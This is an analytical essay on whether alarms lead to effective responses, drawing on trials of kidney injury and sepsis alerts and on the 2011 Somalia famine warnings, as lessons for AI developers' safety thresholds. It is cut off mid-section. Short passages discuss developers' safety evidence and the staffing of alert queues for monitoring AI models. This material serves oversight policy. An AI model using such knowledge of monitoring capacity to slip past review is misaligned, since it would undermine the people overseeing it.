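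The pop-up let doctors add kidney injury to the patient's list of problems and open a menu of blood tests, urine tests and kidney scans. The researchers included only options with minimal risk, so they left out intravenous fluids. The pop-up also did not identify which of a patient's medicines might be doing harm. The researchers taught staff how to define the condition and how the alert worked, but did not suggest how to care for patients, so doctors had to choose the treatment themselves.

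The main outcome was whether a patient's kidney injury progressed to a more severe stage, or the patient needed dialysis or died, within 14 days. This happened to 21.3 percent of patients with alerts and 20.9 percent of those without. Wilson and colleagues had hoped to reduce the rate by a fifth. Their estimate was compatible with effects from a 7 percent reduction to a 13 percent increase, so the trial is strong evidence against a reduction that large.

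Doctors did respond to the alerts, though not by much.

| What clinicians did | With alerts | Without alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded the kidney injury | 70.0% | 63.0% |
| Measured creatinine again | 87.2% | 85.2% |
| Ordered an intravenous fluid drip | 38.4% | 34.8% |
| Ordered a urine test | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Consulted a kidney specialist within 14 days | 23.8% | 23.9% |

In decision theory, a test has no value if no result would change a decision. The alerts did change some decisions, but patients still did no better. Possible explanations are that the changes were too small to matter, or that the extra fluids and tests do little for most people with kidney injury. The Yale trial could not distinguish between these explanations because it did not specify a treatment for doctors to use.

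### More deaths in two hospitals

In the two non-teaching hospitals, patients with alerts died more often than those without, a worrying difference that the average for all six hospitals did not show. These two hospitals had 765 of the patients. Within 14 days, 59 people with alerts died (15.6 percent), compared with 33 without alerts (8.6 percent). If the alerts caused the whole difference, they led to about 27 deaths.

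There are good reasons to take this seriously. The researchers had planned to analyse each hospital separately, and they added a test for differences between hospitals before alerts began at either of these two. A gap this large would arise by chance only about 3 times in 1,000 in a single comparison. The death rate among usual-care patients was the same as in the two years before the trial, so they had probably not just been lucky. After adjusting for age, illness and other differences between the groups, the increase in risk was still 58 percent, down from 82 percent.

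However, the researchers split the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results, and there are many ways to divide patients and outcomes. If they could have noticed a striking result in any of 20 independent comparisons, the chance of finding at least one this extreme by luck would be about 6 percent:

1 − 0.997²⁰ ≈ 0.06

The four teaching hospitals showed no such harm. Their death rate was 7.9 percent with alerts and 9.0 percent without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Across all six hospitals, the rate was 8.9 percent in both groups. If the split is taken to mean that alerts killed about 27 people in two hospitals, the same arithmetic implies that they saved about 27 lives in the other four.

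Nobody found a cause. The researchers suspected that doctors had given too much fluid, but allowing for fluids did not explain the deaths. In a 2025 lecture, *A Trial of a “Kidney Action Team” for Hospitalized Patients*, Wilson listed the other explanations his team had tested, including diuretics, the dye used in some scans, specialist consultations and the number of other alerts. None accounted for as much as 3 percent of the effect. One guess is that the alerts distracted staff from more important work, and another is that they made doctors feel they had to do something even when it was not useful.

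In their 2021 paper, Wilson and colleagues called the finding "hypothesis generating" and said it was premature to blame the hospitals' non-teaching status. They also wrote that the assumption of minimal risk had "proved incorrect", which is too strong for this evidence. The trial shows that alerts might be dangerous in some hospitals, which is a good reason to test them before installing them everywhere. The trial's independent safety board did not analyze hospitals separately, so it could have missed serious harm in the two smaller ones.

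### Adding a response to the alert

Wilson argued in the lecture that an alert cannot work if doctors already know about the problem, do not care about it, have no specific action to take, or take an action that makes no difference. Most doctors care about kidney injury, and many do not know that their patient has it. He thought the main obstacles were that doctors lacked useful actions to take and were unsure whether the actions they did take helped.

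Researchers have tried several ways of giving doctors something to do in response to an alert. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested pop-ups that prompted doctors to stop certain medicines. In *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024), doctors in Nanjing received a text message with general advice and a telephone number for kidney specialists. *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Aklilu, Menez and colleagues) tested advice tailored to each patient by a physician and a pharmacist, who aimed to send it within an hour of the alert.

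| Trial | Patients | Change in care, with v. without the alert or advice | Main outcome, with v. without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, 2023 | 5,060 | Stopped at least one targeted medicine: 61.1% v. 55.9% | Worse injury, dialysis or death: 23.1% v. 25.3% |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | 2,208 | Gave new intravenous fluids: 82.6% v. 61.8% | Median fall in kidney filtering rate: 3.7 v. 2.9 units |
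| Aklilu and colleagues, 2024 | 4,003 | Carried out recommendations: 33.8% v. 24.3% | Worse injury, dialysis or death: 19.8% v. 18.4% |

None of the differences in the main outcomes was statistically significant. The medicine trial came closest to a benefit. Its results for each type of medicine help explain why a response can fail. Doctors already stopped anti-inflammatory painkillers for 79 percent of patients without an alert, so the alert could add little. It had more effect on certain blood pressure medicines, which doctors stopped for 71 percent of patients with alerts and 62 percent without, but this did not improve outcomes. Those medicines reduce the kidneys' filtering pressure but may also increase their blood supply, so stopping them could both help and harm the kidneys.

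Among patients taking acid-reducing medicines, 27 percent had a bad outcome with alerts, compared with 31 percent without. But doctors stopped the medicine for only 22 percent of these patients with alerts, compared with 17 percent without, and the researchers estimated that stopping it accounted for about a tenth of the benefit. The difference in outcomes might be due to chance, or these patients, who were sicker than the others, might have benefited from closer attention in general.

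The Nanjing result is more discouraging because doctors there changed their behaviour a lot, yet patients' kidneys did no better. Doctors ordered urine tests for 36 percent of patients with alerts and 13 percent of those without, and more than halved the use of anti-inflammatory painkillers. Every alert gave the same advice, although extra fluid that helps a dehydrated patient can be dangerous for someone with heart failure. In surgical intensive care, more patients in the alert group had dialysis, but this was one of several exploratory comparisons and may have been due to chance.

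Aklilu and colleagues tried to solve this problem by tailoring the advice. They wrote recommendations for every patient but sent them for only half, to see how many of the recommendations doctors would have followed anyway. Sending the advice led to only about one extra completed recommendation for every three patients. Even so, Wilson reports that 147 of the 188 doctors who answered a survey found it helpful. Approval from the people who receive an alarm is therefore weak evidence that it works.

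Small changes in care also make a useful treatment hard to detect:

change in outcome = change in the share of patients treated × effect of the treatment

If a treatment reduces a patient's risk of a bad outcome from 20 to 15 percent, and an alert leads doctors to give it to an extra 10 percent of patients, the overall rate falls by only half a percentage point, which even a trial with 6,000 patients would probably miss. The trial by Aklilu and colleagues is therefore stronger evidence about whether doctors follow advice than about whether the advice is good. The Nanjing trial is better evidence that the usual measures do little, at least when doctors apply them to everyone.

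### Prevention after surgery

A European trial shows that a response can work if staff use it early enough. Zarbock, Ostermann and colleagues (*A preventive care strategy to reduce moderate or severe acute kidney injury*, 2025) used a urine test in 34 hospitals to find patients with kidney stress after major surgery. They randomly assigned about 1,180 of these patients to usual care or a bundle of preventive measures, which included avoiding harmful medicines and closely monitoring circulation.

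Moderate or severe kidney injury developed in 14.4 percent of patients assigned to the bundle and 22.3 percent of the others, or about one case prevented for every 13 patients assigned to it. *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients* (Churpek, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) reports that adherence to the bundle was 47 percent among patients assigned to it and 5 percent among the others, a far larger change in care than most alerts produce.

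This is the best evidence that attaching a response can help, but everyone in the comparison had already tested positive, so the trial measured the value of the bundle, not of the test. The test would be useful mainly for finding the patients who need extra care when staff cannot give it to everyone. The bundle prevented injuries in people recovering from surgery, but it may not help patients whose kidneys are already failing.

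Early advice is not enough if doctors do not follow it. Churpek and colleagues used a machine-learning score in Chicago to identify 180 patients at risk, then sent a kidney specialist to see half of them. Kidney injury developed in 42 percent of patients who had the early visit and 36 percent of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Doctors fully followed only 41 percent of the specialists' early advice about medicines, fluids and blood pressure support, compared with 68 percent in the other group, where specialists came only if a problem had appeared. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but it suggests that people take advice less seriously before harm is visible.

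### Why some studies looked better

*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no clear effect on deaths, whether or not the alerts came with recommendations or a care bundle. Alerts appeared to reduce the risk of kidney injury getting worse, by 9 percent overall and by 15 percent when they came with either of these.

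The reduction is encouraging for attached responses but hard to trust, because randomised and non-randomised studies gave significantly different results. None of the three randomised trials in this part of the analysis, the two from Yale and the one from Nanjing, found a significant reduction. Studies that compare patients before and after a hospital installs alerts can be misleading, because alerts also lead doctors to find milder cases. Suppose a hospital knows of 100 cases, of which 20 get worse. After it installs alerts, it finds another 50 cases, all mild, of which 5 get worse. The rate falls from 20 to about 17 percent, although no patient has done any better.

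Selby, Casula and colleagues (2019) avoided some of these problems in *An organizational level program of intervention for AKI* by introducing alerts, a care bundle and staff training in five British hospitals in random order. Deaths within 30 days did not fall, but patients went home sooner. The number of recorded cases rose, probably because staff recognised more of them. Shorter stays benefit patients and hospitals, but the health service had hoped for much more when it made detection compulsory.

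Chen and colleagues also found that alerts increased the number of patients given dialysis from about 59 to 68 per 1,000, but they rated the certainty of this evidence as very low. Some patients need dialysis to survive, so the increase is not necessarily harmful. But dialysis is unpleasant and risky, and without a clear fall in deaths, it is harder to argue that the extra patients needed it.

Other medical software has a similar record. *The effect of clinical decision support systems on clinical outcomes* cites a review in which 57 percent of studies found that such software changed what practitioners did, but only 30 percent found that patients benefited.

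### How AI thresholds differ

Kidney researchers could discover that alerts were not working because they had thousands of patients, alerts that repeated daily, and outcomes they could count within two weeks. AI developers have none of these advantages. They release a few leading models a year, cannot randomly choose half of them to release without safeguards, and hope never to observe the outcome that matters most. If a company responds to an alarm and no catastrophe follows, it learns very little about whether the response worked.

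Developers therefore have to rely on intermediate measures, such as how many jailbreaks their classifiers block or how many security controls they have installed. In Nanjing, the intermediate measures improved greatly, but patients did no better. A company that runs more tests and publishes more reports after an alarm may also have done nothing to reduce the danger. Blocked jailbreaks are better evidence than reports, because blocking weapons advice directly interferes with the harm, but outsiders should still ask developers to explain how each measure would prevent it.

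The comparison also understates how useful an alarm could be to an AI company. Kidney injury can worsen within days, so a doctor cannot invent a treatment in time for the patient who set off the alert, whereas an AI company can postpone a release while its engineers build a safeguard. The kidney trials are strong evidence that an alarm helps little when people must act at once and have no effective treatment, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a company could find a response in six months.

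Kidney alerts were also useful for research, even when they did not help the patients who triggered them. The software at Yale identified patients and assigned them to groups automatically, which let Wilson and colleagues test the alert on 6,030 people in less than two years. Hospitals that installed alerts without a comparison group could not tell whether the alerts made any difference. AI developers could likewise use an early warning to test candidate safeguards.

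## Sepsis and deterioration alerts, where treatment exists but staff time is short

Doctors can treat sepsis, a reaction to infection that can make the organs fail. A sepsis alert should therefore be more useful than a kidney injury alert, as long as somebody has time to respond. Staff on a busy ward may not have time, and most of the alerts are false.

### Why hours matter in sepsis

About 1.7 million American adults develop sepsis each year and about 270,000 of them die, according to Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent*. Sepsis can kill within hours. Antibiotics treat the infection, and fluids from a drip help maintain blood pressure. If fluids are not enough, doctors add vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels.

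Sepsis is harder to recognise than to start treating. NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought* lists fever, a fast heart rate and a low white blood cell count among the common signs, but other conditions cause them too. No single test reliably identifies sepsis (Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues, 2026, *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts*). Patients who get antibiotics and fluids promptly are less likely to die, although this may be partly because doctors treat the clearest cases fastest.

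Hospitals use software to find patients with sepsis sooner. Some programs apply a simple rule, such as counting a patient's warning signs. Others use machine learning to combine dozens of measurements into a score. Deterioration alerts work similarly but cover sudden decline from any cause. In a survey by Honeyford and colleagues, 59 of 85 English hospital trusts with digital records used digital sepsis alerts.

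### How staff come to ignore alerts

Alarm fatigue, in which staff ignore alarms or answer them late, can be a reasonable response to experience. A nurse who has checked 20 alerts without finding sepsis has good reason to finish giving another patient's medicine before checking the next alert, but she will also be late when a patient does have sepsis.

Karin Molander, an emergency doctor who chairs the nonprofit Sepsis Alliance, told Scientific American that many programs had such high false-alarm rates that staff were "turning off that alert without even acknowledging it". Some alerts go unanswered even when hospitals train staff to respond. In SCREEN, a large Saudi trial that included such training, nurses acknowledged alerts for 73 percent of the patients who triggered them and doctors for 72 percent, according to Critical Care Reviews' detailed summary of the trial, *Electronic Sepsis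 Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*.

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. The alerts came from a model made by Epic, a company that makes patient-record software for many hospitals. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the model's alerts at Michigan and elsewhere. Between the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35 percent, but alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day. The daily rate rose from about one alert for every ten patients to about two.

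Many of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and the remaining patients were sicker on average. The researchers did not measure the alerts' accuracy. Even correct alerts take time to check, and nurses had less time than usual. Hospitals had also designed their sepsis procedures mainly for bacterial infections, so the standard response did not always suit a patient with a virus. A more accurate model would not have solved the shortage of nursing time or made the procedures suit these patients.

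Pausing the alerts was defensible, though it also stopped warnings about patients with ordinary bacterial sepsis. The hospital had set up its alerts for normal conditions, and they became unmanageable in an emergency, when more patients than usual were in danger.

### Why an accurate score produces mostly false alarms

Researchers often summarise a score's accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score gives 1.

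Epic released a second sepsis model in 2022. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested it on 31,951 hospital stays near Boston while it ran without showing its scores to staff. Its AUC was 0.86 for hospital stays, which is very good, and 0.62 for individual predictions, which is not much better than guessing.

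The higher figure comes from giving each patient a single score. For patients who developed sepsis, the researchers used the highest score from the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else, the highest from the whole stay. This method ignores false alarms raised more than eight hours before a patient developed sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tended to leave within a few hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them.

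For the lower figure, the researchers took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours, repeated this every hour, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. If a patient triggers alerts on Monday and Tuesday, then again on Wednesday shortly before she develops sepsis, counting by hospital stay records one success. The hourly method also counts the Monday and Tuesday alerts as false, which is closer to the experience of the nurses who examined her on those days and found no sepsis.

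Sepsis occurred in only 3.3 percent of the stays. At the alert level that Epic recommended for a first evaluation, the model flagged 650 of the 1,049 stays with sepsis and about 3,800 without it, or about six false alarms for every true one. When each prediction is counted separately, there were about 24 false alarms for every true one, because few patients develop sepsis in any particular eight hours. Some of those 24 would be repeated warnings about the same patient, so staff would have to examine fewer than 24 people for each true alarm.

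Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell to 0.53. An early false alarm could mute a later warning that staff needed. Adjusting the model to local patients might have improved its accuracy, but the hospitals in the study had not done this.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems that had made this adjustment. The researchers set the alert level at each system to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases. The table also includes results from Boston, where the alert level caught 62 percent.

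| Health system | AUC per stay | AUC per prediction | Alerts to check for each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.75 | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.81 | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 0.84 | 22 |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 0.85 | 21 |
| Tufts Medicine, Boston | 0.86 | 0.62 | 25 |

The last two columns count sepsis within the next 12 hours, or eight hours in Boston, so the Boston row is an imperfect comparison. The burden was heavy everywhere, even where the model was quite accurate. Wong and colleagues found that muting reduced the number of alerts, but most of those that remained were still false.

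To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, Michigan had to alert staff at a score of 14 and Emory at 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could overwhelm its staff with alerts or miss many patients. At Michigan, the model had no reliable score for 30 percent of sepsis cases, because those patients became septic in their first hour, before a blood count was available.

Still, the true alerts could be useful. At Emory, half of them came at least 1.4 hours before staff first acted on suspected sepsis, and at Michigan, half came at least 7.1 hours before. If checking an alert takes ten minutes, staff spend between three and a half and six hours on alerts for each case of sepsis. If the earlier warning saves one in 50 patients with sepsis, the hospital would spend roughly 175 to 290 hours of staff time for each life saved. That would be good value if the hospital could hire people to do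 the work, but otherwise those hours would come out of the care of other patients.

### The SCREEN trial

SCREEN tested a much simpler alert in five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021. The software alerted nurses and doctors if a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. It recommended a bedside examination and suggested tests and treatments. According to NEJM Journal Watch, staff were trained in how to respond and expected to document what they did.

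The researchers randomly divided 45 wards into nine groups. At first, the software ran on every ward without showing staff its alerts. The researchers then made the alerts visible to one group after another, usually at two-month intervals, until all the wards had them. They analysed 60,055 patients on 43 wards, leaving out two wards and some periods when hospitals had turned wards into intensive care units for COVID-19.

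Of the patients on wards with visible alerts, 3.2 percent died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1 percent of the others. But after the researchers adjusted for differences between wards and changes over time, the risk of death was 15 percent lower with alerts (plausible range 7 to 23 percent).

Both results can be right, because most patients without alerts came from the early months and most patients with alerts came later. Suppose 3 percent of early patients die. Later patients are sicker, and 3.6 percent of them would die without alerts. If alerts reduce that rate by 15 percent, 3.06 percent die. The crude death rates are then almost the same, even though the alerts saved lives.

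Later patients seem to have been sicker in some ways. About 12 percent of the group with alerts had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5 percent of the group without, and more of the alert group had weakened immune systems. But a smaller share of the alert group met the alert's criteria (14.6 percent compared with 17.6 percent), so it is hard to say how much sicker they were overall.

In the middle months, some wards had alerts and others did not, so the researchers could estimate what would have happened without alerts. This is a strength of the design, but the pandemic may have affected wards differently in the same month, and the 15 percent figure depends on how well a statistical model adjusted for those differences.

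Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* objects to this dependence and calls the benefit minuscule. It estimates one life saved per 1,000 patients from the difference of 0.1 percentage points in crude death rates. But the crude death rate was slightly higher with the alerts, so that difference shows no benefit. The adjusted result implies one life saved for every 206 patients screened, or about 140 lives in the trial, which would be a large benefit from cheap software. The main doubt is therefore whether the adjusted result is right.

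A rough check suggests that the 15 percent estimate may be too high. One life per 206 patients is about 3.3 lives for every 100 patients who triggered an alert. But with visible alerts, only about 9 more in every 100 of these patients received new antibiotics, and about 8 more received fluids within 12 hours. For the estimate to be right, this extra treatment would have had to save one life for every three to five people who received it. Some patients may also have received antibiotics sooner than they otherwise would have, which could explain part of the benefit, but probably not enough to remove the doubt about the estimate.

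Sensible Medicine also criticises the trial for counting only deaths in hospital, since a patient who went home and died the next day would count as a survivor. It also points to signs of overtreatment. After adjustment, patients with alerts were more likely to start dialysis, to need an emergency resuscitation team and to catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotics. They were less likely to need vasopressors or to acquire bacteria that resist several drugs. Some studies of kidney alerts also found an increase in dialysis.

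SCREEN is reasonable evidence that a crude alert can help when hospitals train staff to respond to it, but weaker evidence about how many lives the alert saves.

### Faster treatment at Johns Hopkins

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed a machine-learning alert called TREWS and used it at five hospitals for two years, covering more than 17,000 patients with sepsis. According to Scientific American, patients received treatment nearly two hours sooner on average and their death rate was 18 percent lower. Staff evaluated 89 percent of the alerts. The alert appeared in a corner of the patient's record with a list of reasons, and doctors could keep working without dismissing it.

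The 18 percent comes from comparing patients whose alerts staff confirmed quickly with patients whose alerts they confirmed later or not at all. Everyone in the comparison had an alert, so it cannot show how many patients would have died without one. The comparison is better evidence that responding quickly helps, but this is still uncertain because doctors may respond fastest when a patient has typical symptoms or when the ward has plenty of staff, and those patients might do better anyway. The researchers could adjust for recorded illnesses, but not for everything a doctor notices at the bedside.

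Suchi Saria led the research and also founded Bayesian Health, which sells the system. The claim that it cut false alarms tenfold comes from the company's press release. The staff's willingness to look at the alerts is encouraging, but doctors in the kidney trials also changed their behaviour, without clear benefit to patients.

Randomised trials have been less encouraging. In *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality*, Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck (2025) combined seven trials covering 3,409 sepsis patients. Their search ended before SCREEN appeared. The odds of death were 16 percent lower with alerts, but the plausible range ran from a 40 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase. They concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend screening, although international guidelines strongly recommend it.

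In the four trials that measured time to antibiotics, patients with alerts received them only about five minutes sooner on average. An alert that barely speeds up treatment is unlikely to save many lives, even if the treatment works well. These trials are therefore weak evidence against an alert that gets patients treated two hours sooner, though they show that installing an alert often doesn't speed up treatment that much.

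### Alerts and outreach teams in England

If staff time limits the benefit of alerts, hospitals with more people available to respond should get better results from them. The English evidence is consistent with this but does not test it directly.

Honeyford, Timney and colleagues (2025), in *Digital innovation in healthcare*, compared deaths among patients with serious infections before and after four NHS trusts changed their systems. They adjusted for the patients' age and health and for whether deaths had already been rising or falling.

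| Trust | Change | Adjusted change in odds of death |
|---|---|---|
| A | Paper screening form | No clear change |
| B | Digital sepsis alert | No clear change |
| C | Digital sepsis alert that included blood tests | 17% lower |
| D | New electronic records, no sepsis alert | 27% higher |

Trust C had the only clear overall benefit. The paper's text puts the reduction at 14 percent, less than in its results table. In trusts A and B, deaths fell among older patients but not younger ones. The researchers checked patients with stomach or upper bowel bleeding, whom a sepsis alert should not help, and found no significant fall in deaths. This makes a general improvement in care a less likely explanation for Trust C's result.

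The researchers thought the apparent increase in deaths at Trust D probably came from changes in how staff recorded illnesses. If such changes can shift the odds of death by 27 percent in one trust, they could also produce some of the 17 percent improvement in another.

In a separate part of the project, researchers interviewed 22 health professionals at three trusts and observed staff at two of them. They concluded that alerts were more useful where an emergency outreach team was available day and night. Such a team brings people with intensive care experience to patients who get worse on ordinary wards. Staff at two sites also said heavy workloads delayed their response to alerts.

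Honeyford and colleagues did not show that Trust C had a better outreach team than the others, or that patients survived more often where a team was available. They suggested that Trust C's alert may have worked better because it included blood tests, in which case the quality of the alert would be part of the explanation. All three sites were large, well-resourced university hospitals, where a staff shortage might matter less than in a small hospital.

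### Rapid response teams in New Jersey

RWJBarnabas Health, a health system in New Jersey, sent its alerts directly to a team that could act on them. It used the Epic Deterioration Index, a score that updates every 15 minutes from 31 items in a patient's record. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared six early warning scores at seven Yale hospitals and found that this one was among the less accurate.

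Becker's Hospital Review reports that a committee began checking the score at the main hospital in February 2023. The committee adjusted the alerts because they were too sensitive, and decided to send them to the rapid response team instead of the patient's own nurse or doctor. The team consists of a nurse and a doctor or other senior clinician who can come quickly to any ward. A score above 60 sends a notification to the team's phones.

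Researchers at RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers University studied 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals and published the results in *NEJM AI* (RWJBarnabas Health, 2026). Rapid response teams attended 25.3 percent of these patients' stays before the change and 37.5 percent afterwards. Mortality fell from 23.1 to 18.6 percent, and the odds of death were 18 percent lower after adjusting for the patients' risk. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly, so the extra visits do not seem to have moved the staff shortage to another part of the hospital.

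This is promising, but the study only compared patients before and after the change. It had no comparison group of hospitals that kept the old system. Other things changed at about the same time. AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%* mentions a new sepsis alert and a programme for reviewing deaths, and the health system was also finishing its move to Epic's records. Any of these could have saved lives or changed which patients received a high score.

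The size of the effect is another reason to doubt that the team visits account for all of it. Odds 18 percent lower would mean about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 high-risk patients, but only about 12 more patients per 100 had a visit, so the extra visits alone would have had to save a life about one time in four. Earlier visits to patients the team would have seen anyway may also have helped, but RWJBarnabas Health itself credits a combination of training, greater awareness, alerts and response teams. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, overstates the evidence in writing that the study "proved" what the early visits achieved.

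Two other studies also connected deterioration scores to a response. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used the same Epic score at an academic hospital, where an alert prompted nurses and doctors to assess the patient together. The researchers compared patients just above and just below the score that triggered an alert. These patients should be much alike, which makes the design stronger than a before-and-after comparison. The alerts reduced the share of patients who needed a rapid response team, intensive care or resuscitation by an estimated 10.4 percentage points.

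The hospital wanted ward staff to act before anyone needed the rapid response team, so it counted a visit from the team as a bad outcome. The New Jersey hospital wanted the team to come sooner, so it counted more visits as a sign that the alerts were working. Both choices make sense, but the number of visits alone cannot show whether patients are better off.

Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study in which patients were 43 percent more likely to receive more intensive care, and significantly less likely to die, when staff received alerts about them. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients may explain part of the benefit.

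### Whether response matters more than accuracy

The studies with larger changes in care mostly report larger reductions in deaths.

| Study | Change in care | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Seven earlier randomised trials | Antibiotics about 5 minutes sooner | No clear change |
| SCREEN | Fluids within 12 hours for 14.4% of patients with alerts, v. 6.8% | 15% lower risk after adjustment, no crude difference |
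| Johns Hopkins | Treatment nearly 2 hours sooner | 18% lower with a fast response |
| New Jersey | Team visits in 37.5% of high-risk stays, v. 25.3% | 18% lower odds after adjustment |

The alerts' accuracy explains the pattern less well. SCREEN used a rule with only three signs, and New Jersey used a score that had done worse than most competing scores. Epic's second sepsis model had an AUC as high as 0.92, but Wong and colleagues did not examine whether it saved lives.

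Weaker study design could also explain the benefits reported from Johns Hopkins and New Jersey, because those studies were less rigorous than the randomised trials and weak designs often exaggerate benefits. None of the studies tested the effect of response capacity directly by giving hospitals the same alert and randomly varying how many people were available to answer it. The evidence therefore only moderately favours response capacity over accuracy as the main limit.

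New Jersey's results also depended on the score being accurate for patients above the alert level. Before the change, almost a quarter of patients whose scores passed 60 died, so the team was going to people in serious danger. A score can be mediocre across all patients and still be useful for finding a small group at very high risk. If the hospitals had chosen a much lower alert level, the team would have spent most of its time with patients who did not need it.

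Suppose a team can visit ten patients a day. A sensitive alert flags 40 patients, four of whom are in danger, and the team has no way to tell which to see first. On average, the team reaches one of the four. A stricter alert flags ten patients and catches two of the four, but the team reaches both. With four times the staff, the sensitive alert would be better, because the team could reach all four. A hospital therefore needs to know how many alerts its staff can answer before it can choose a sensible alert level.

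Hospitals can also save time by muting alerts that nobody needs. New Jersey's software does not notify the team if a patient is in intensive care, is receiving comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert within the past six hours. This is safer than muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after any alert, as in the Boston simulation, because in most of these cases somebody is already looking after the patient or has recently been told to.

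AI companies are more likely to face this problem when they monitor their models' activity than when they test for dangerous capabilities, because monitors can raise many alerts a day. If each of OpenAI's top-priority alerts takes 20 minutes to investigate, two people can clear six an hour. If seven arrived every hour, a queue would build, and staff would soon have to pause harmless work or miss their 30-minute deadline. The company can avoid that choice by having more people on call or deciding in advance which activities to pause automatically when the queue gets too long.

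## Famine warnings in Somalia, 2010–2011

Governments and aid agencies can receive a famine warning and choose to do very little, whereas hospital staff who receive a sepsis alert have a duty to treat the patient. From August 2010, two warning services reported growing danger in southern Somalia. Aid workers knew how to treat malnourished children and help families keep their animals alive, but large sums arrived only after the United Nations declared a famine on July 20, 2011. About 258,000 people died in the crisis.

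### How famine warning works

The US government funds the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which monitors dozens of countries. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization manages the other service, the Food Security and Nutrition Analysis Unit (FSNAU), which covers only Somalia.

Famines usually develop over months, so analysts can often predict them. Southern Somalia has rain from April to June and again from October to December. When the rains fail, farmers lose crops, herders lose animals, and labourers find less work while food gets more expensive. Analysts track rain, harvests and prices, and calculate how much grain a day's wage will buy. In one farming area of Bay region, that amount had fallen by 82 percent by August 2011, so a labourer whose daily wage used to buy 10 kilograms of sorghum could buy less than 2.

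Survey teams also visit a sample of households to check children for malnutrition and ask about recent deaths. Their findings are stronger evidence than forecasts, but a survey can detect starvation only after it has begun.

Analysts use this evidence to place each area on a five-phase scale, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC). *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Bailey, 2012), a report for the British think tank Chatham House, reproduces the version then in use.

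| Phase | Acute malnutrition | Deaths per 10,000 people per day | Main aim of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimal | Under 5% | Under 0.5 | Build resilience |
| 2. Stressed | 5–10% | Under 0.5 | Reduce disaster risk, protect livelihoods |
| 3. Crisis | 10–15% | 0.5–1 | Protect livelihoods, reduce hunger |
| 4. Emergency | 15–30% | 1–2 | Save lives and livelihoods |
| 5. Famine | Over 30% | Over 2 | Prevent widespread death |

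Analysts can classify an area as in famine only if they have evidence of the malnutrition and deaths in the last row, and evidence that at least one household in five has an extreme lack of food. In a district of 100,000 people, the required death rate means more than 20 deaths a day, compared with about 4 at the average rate for sub-Saharan Africa in 2010. Many people have therefore already died by the time the UN can declare a famine.

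The lower phases come early enough for prevention, and the scale sets an aim for each. But the scale does not specify who must pay for the response or when it must start.

### Eleven months of warnings

*2011 famine in South Somalia*, an account of the crisis by Nur, Busili and colleagues on FSNAU's nutrition team, lists the alerts. The funding figures come from Bailey.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
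| August 2010 | FEWS NET warns that La Niña, a Pacific weather pattern, could ruin the harvest due in February |
| November 2, 2010 | FEWS NET advises that supporting livelihoods early could reduce the damage |
| January 26, 2011 | FSNAU reports failed crops and a severe water shortage |
| March 2011 | The two services warn that famine is possible if the next rains fail |
| May 6, 2011 | FEWS NET reports that the April rains were poor |
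| July 20, 2011 | The UN declares famine in two areas; donors have given $309 million |
| August 20, 2011 | Donors have given $625 million |

Between August 2010 and the famine declaration, the two services issued 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings to agencies and donors, but funding hardly increased. After the declaration, donors gave $316 million in a month, about seven times their monthly average over the previous seven months. The declaration prompted governments to act, as Anthropic had hoped reaching a capability threshold would, but it came too late to prevent the famine.

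Aid agencies could not expand treatment as soon as they received the money. Centres for severely malnourished children reached about 7,500 children a month in early 2011 and 9,000 in August, an increase of only 20 percent. FSNAU estimated that 190,000 Somali children were severely malnourished.

### How many people died

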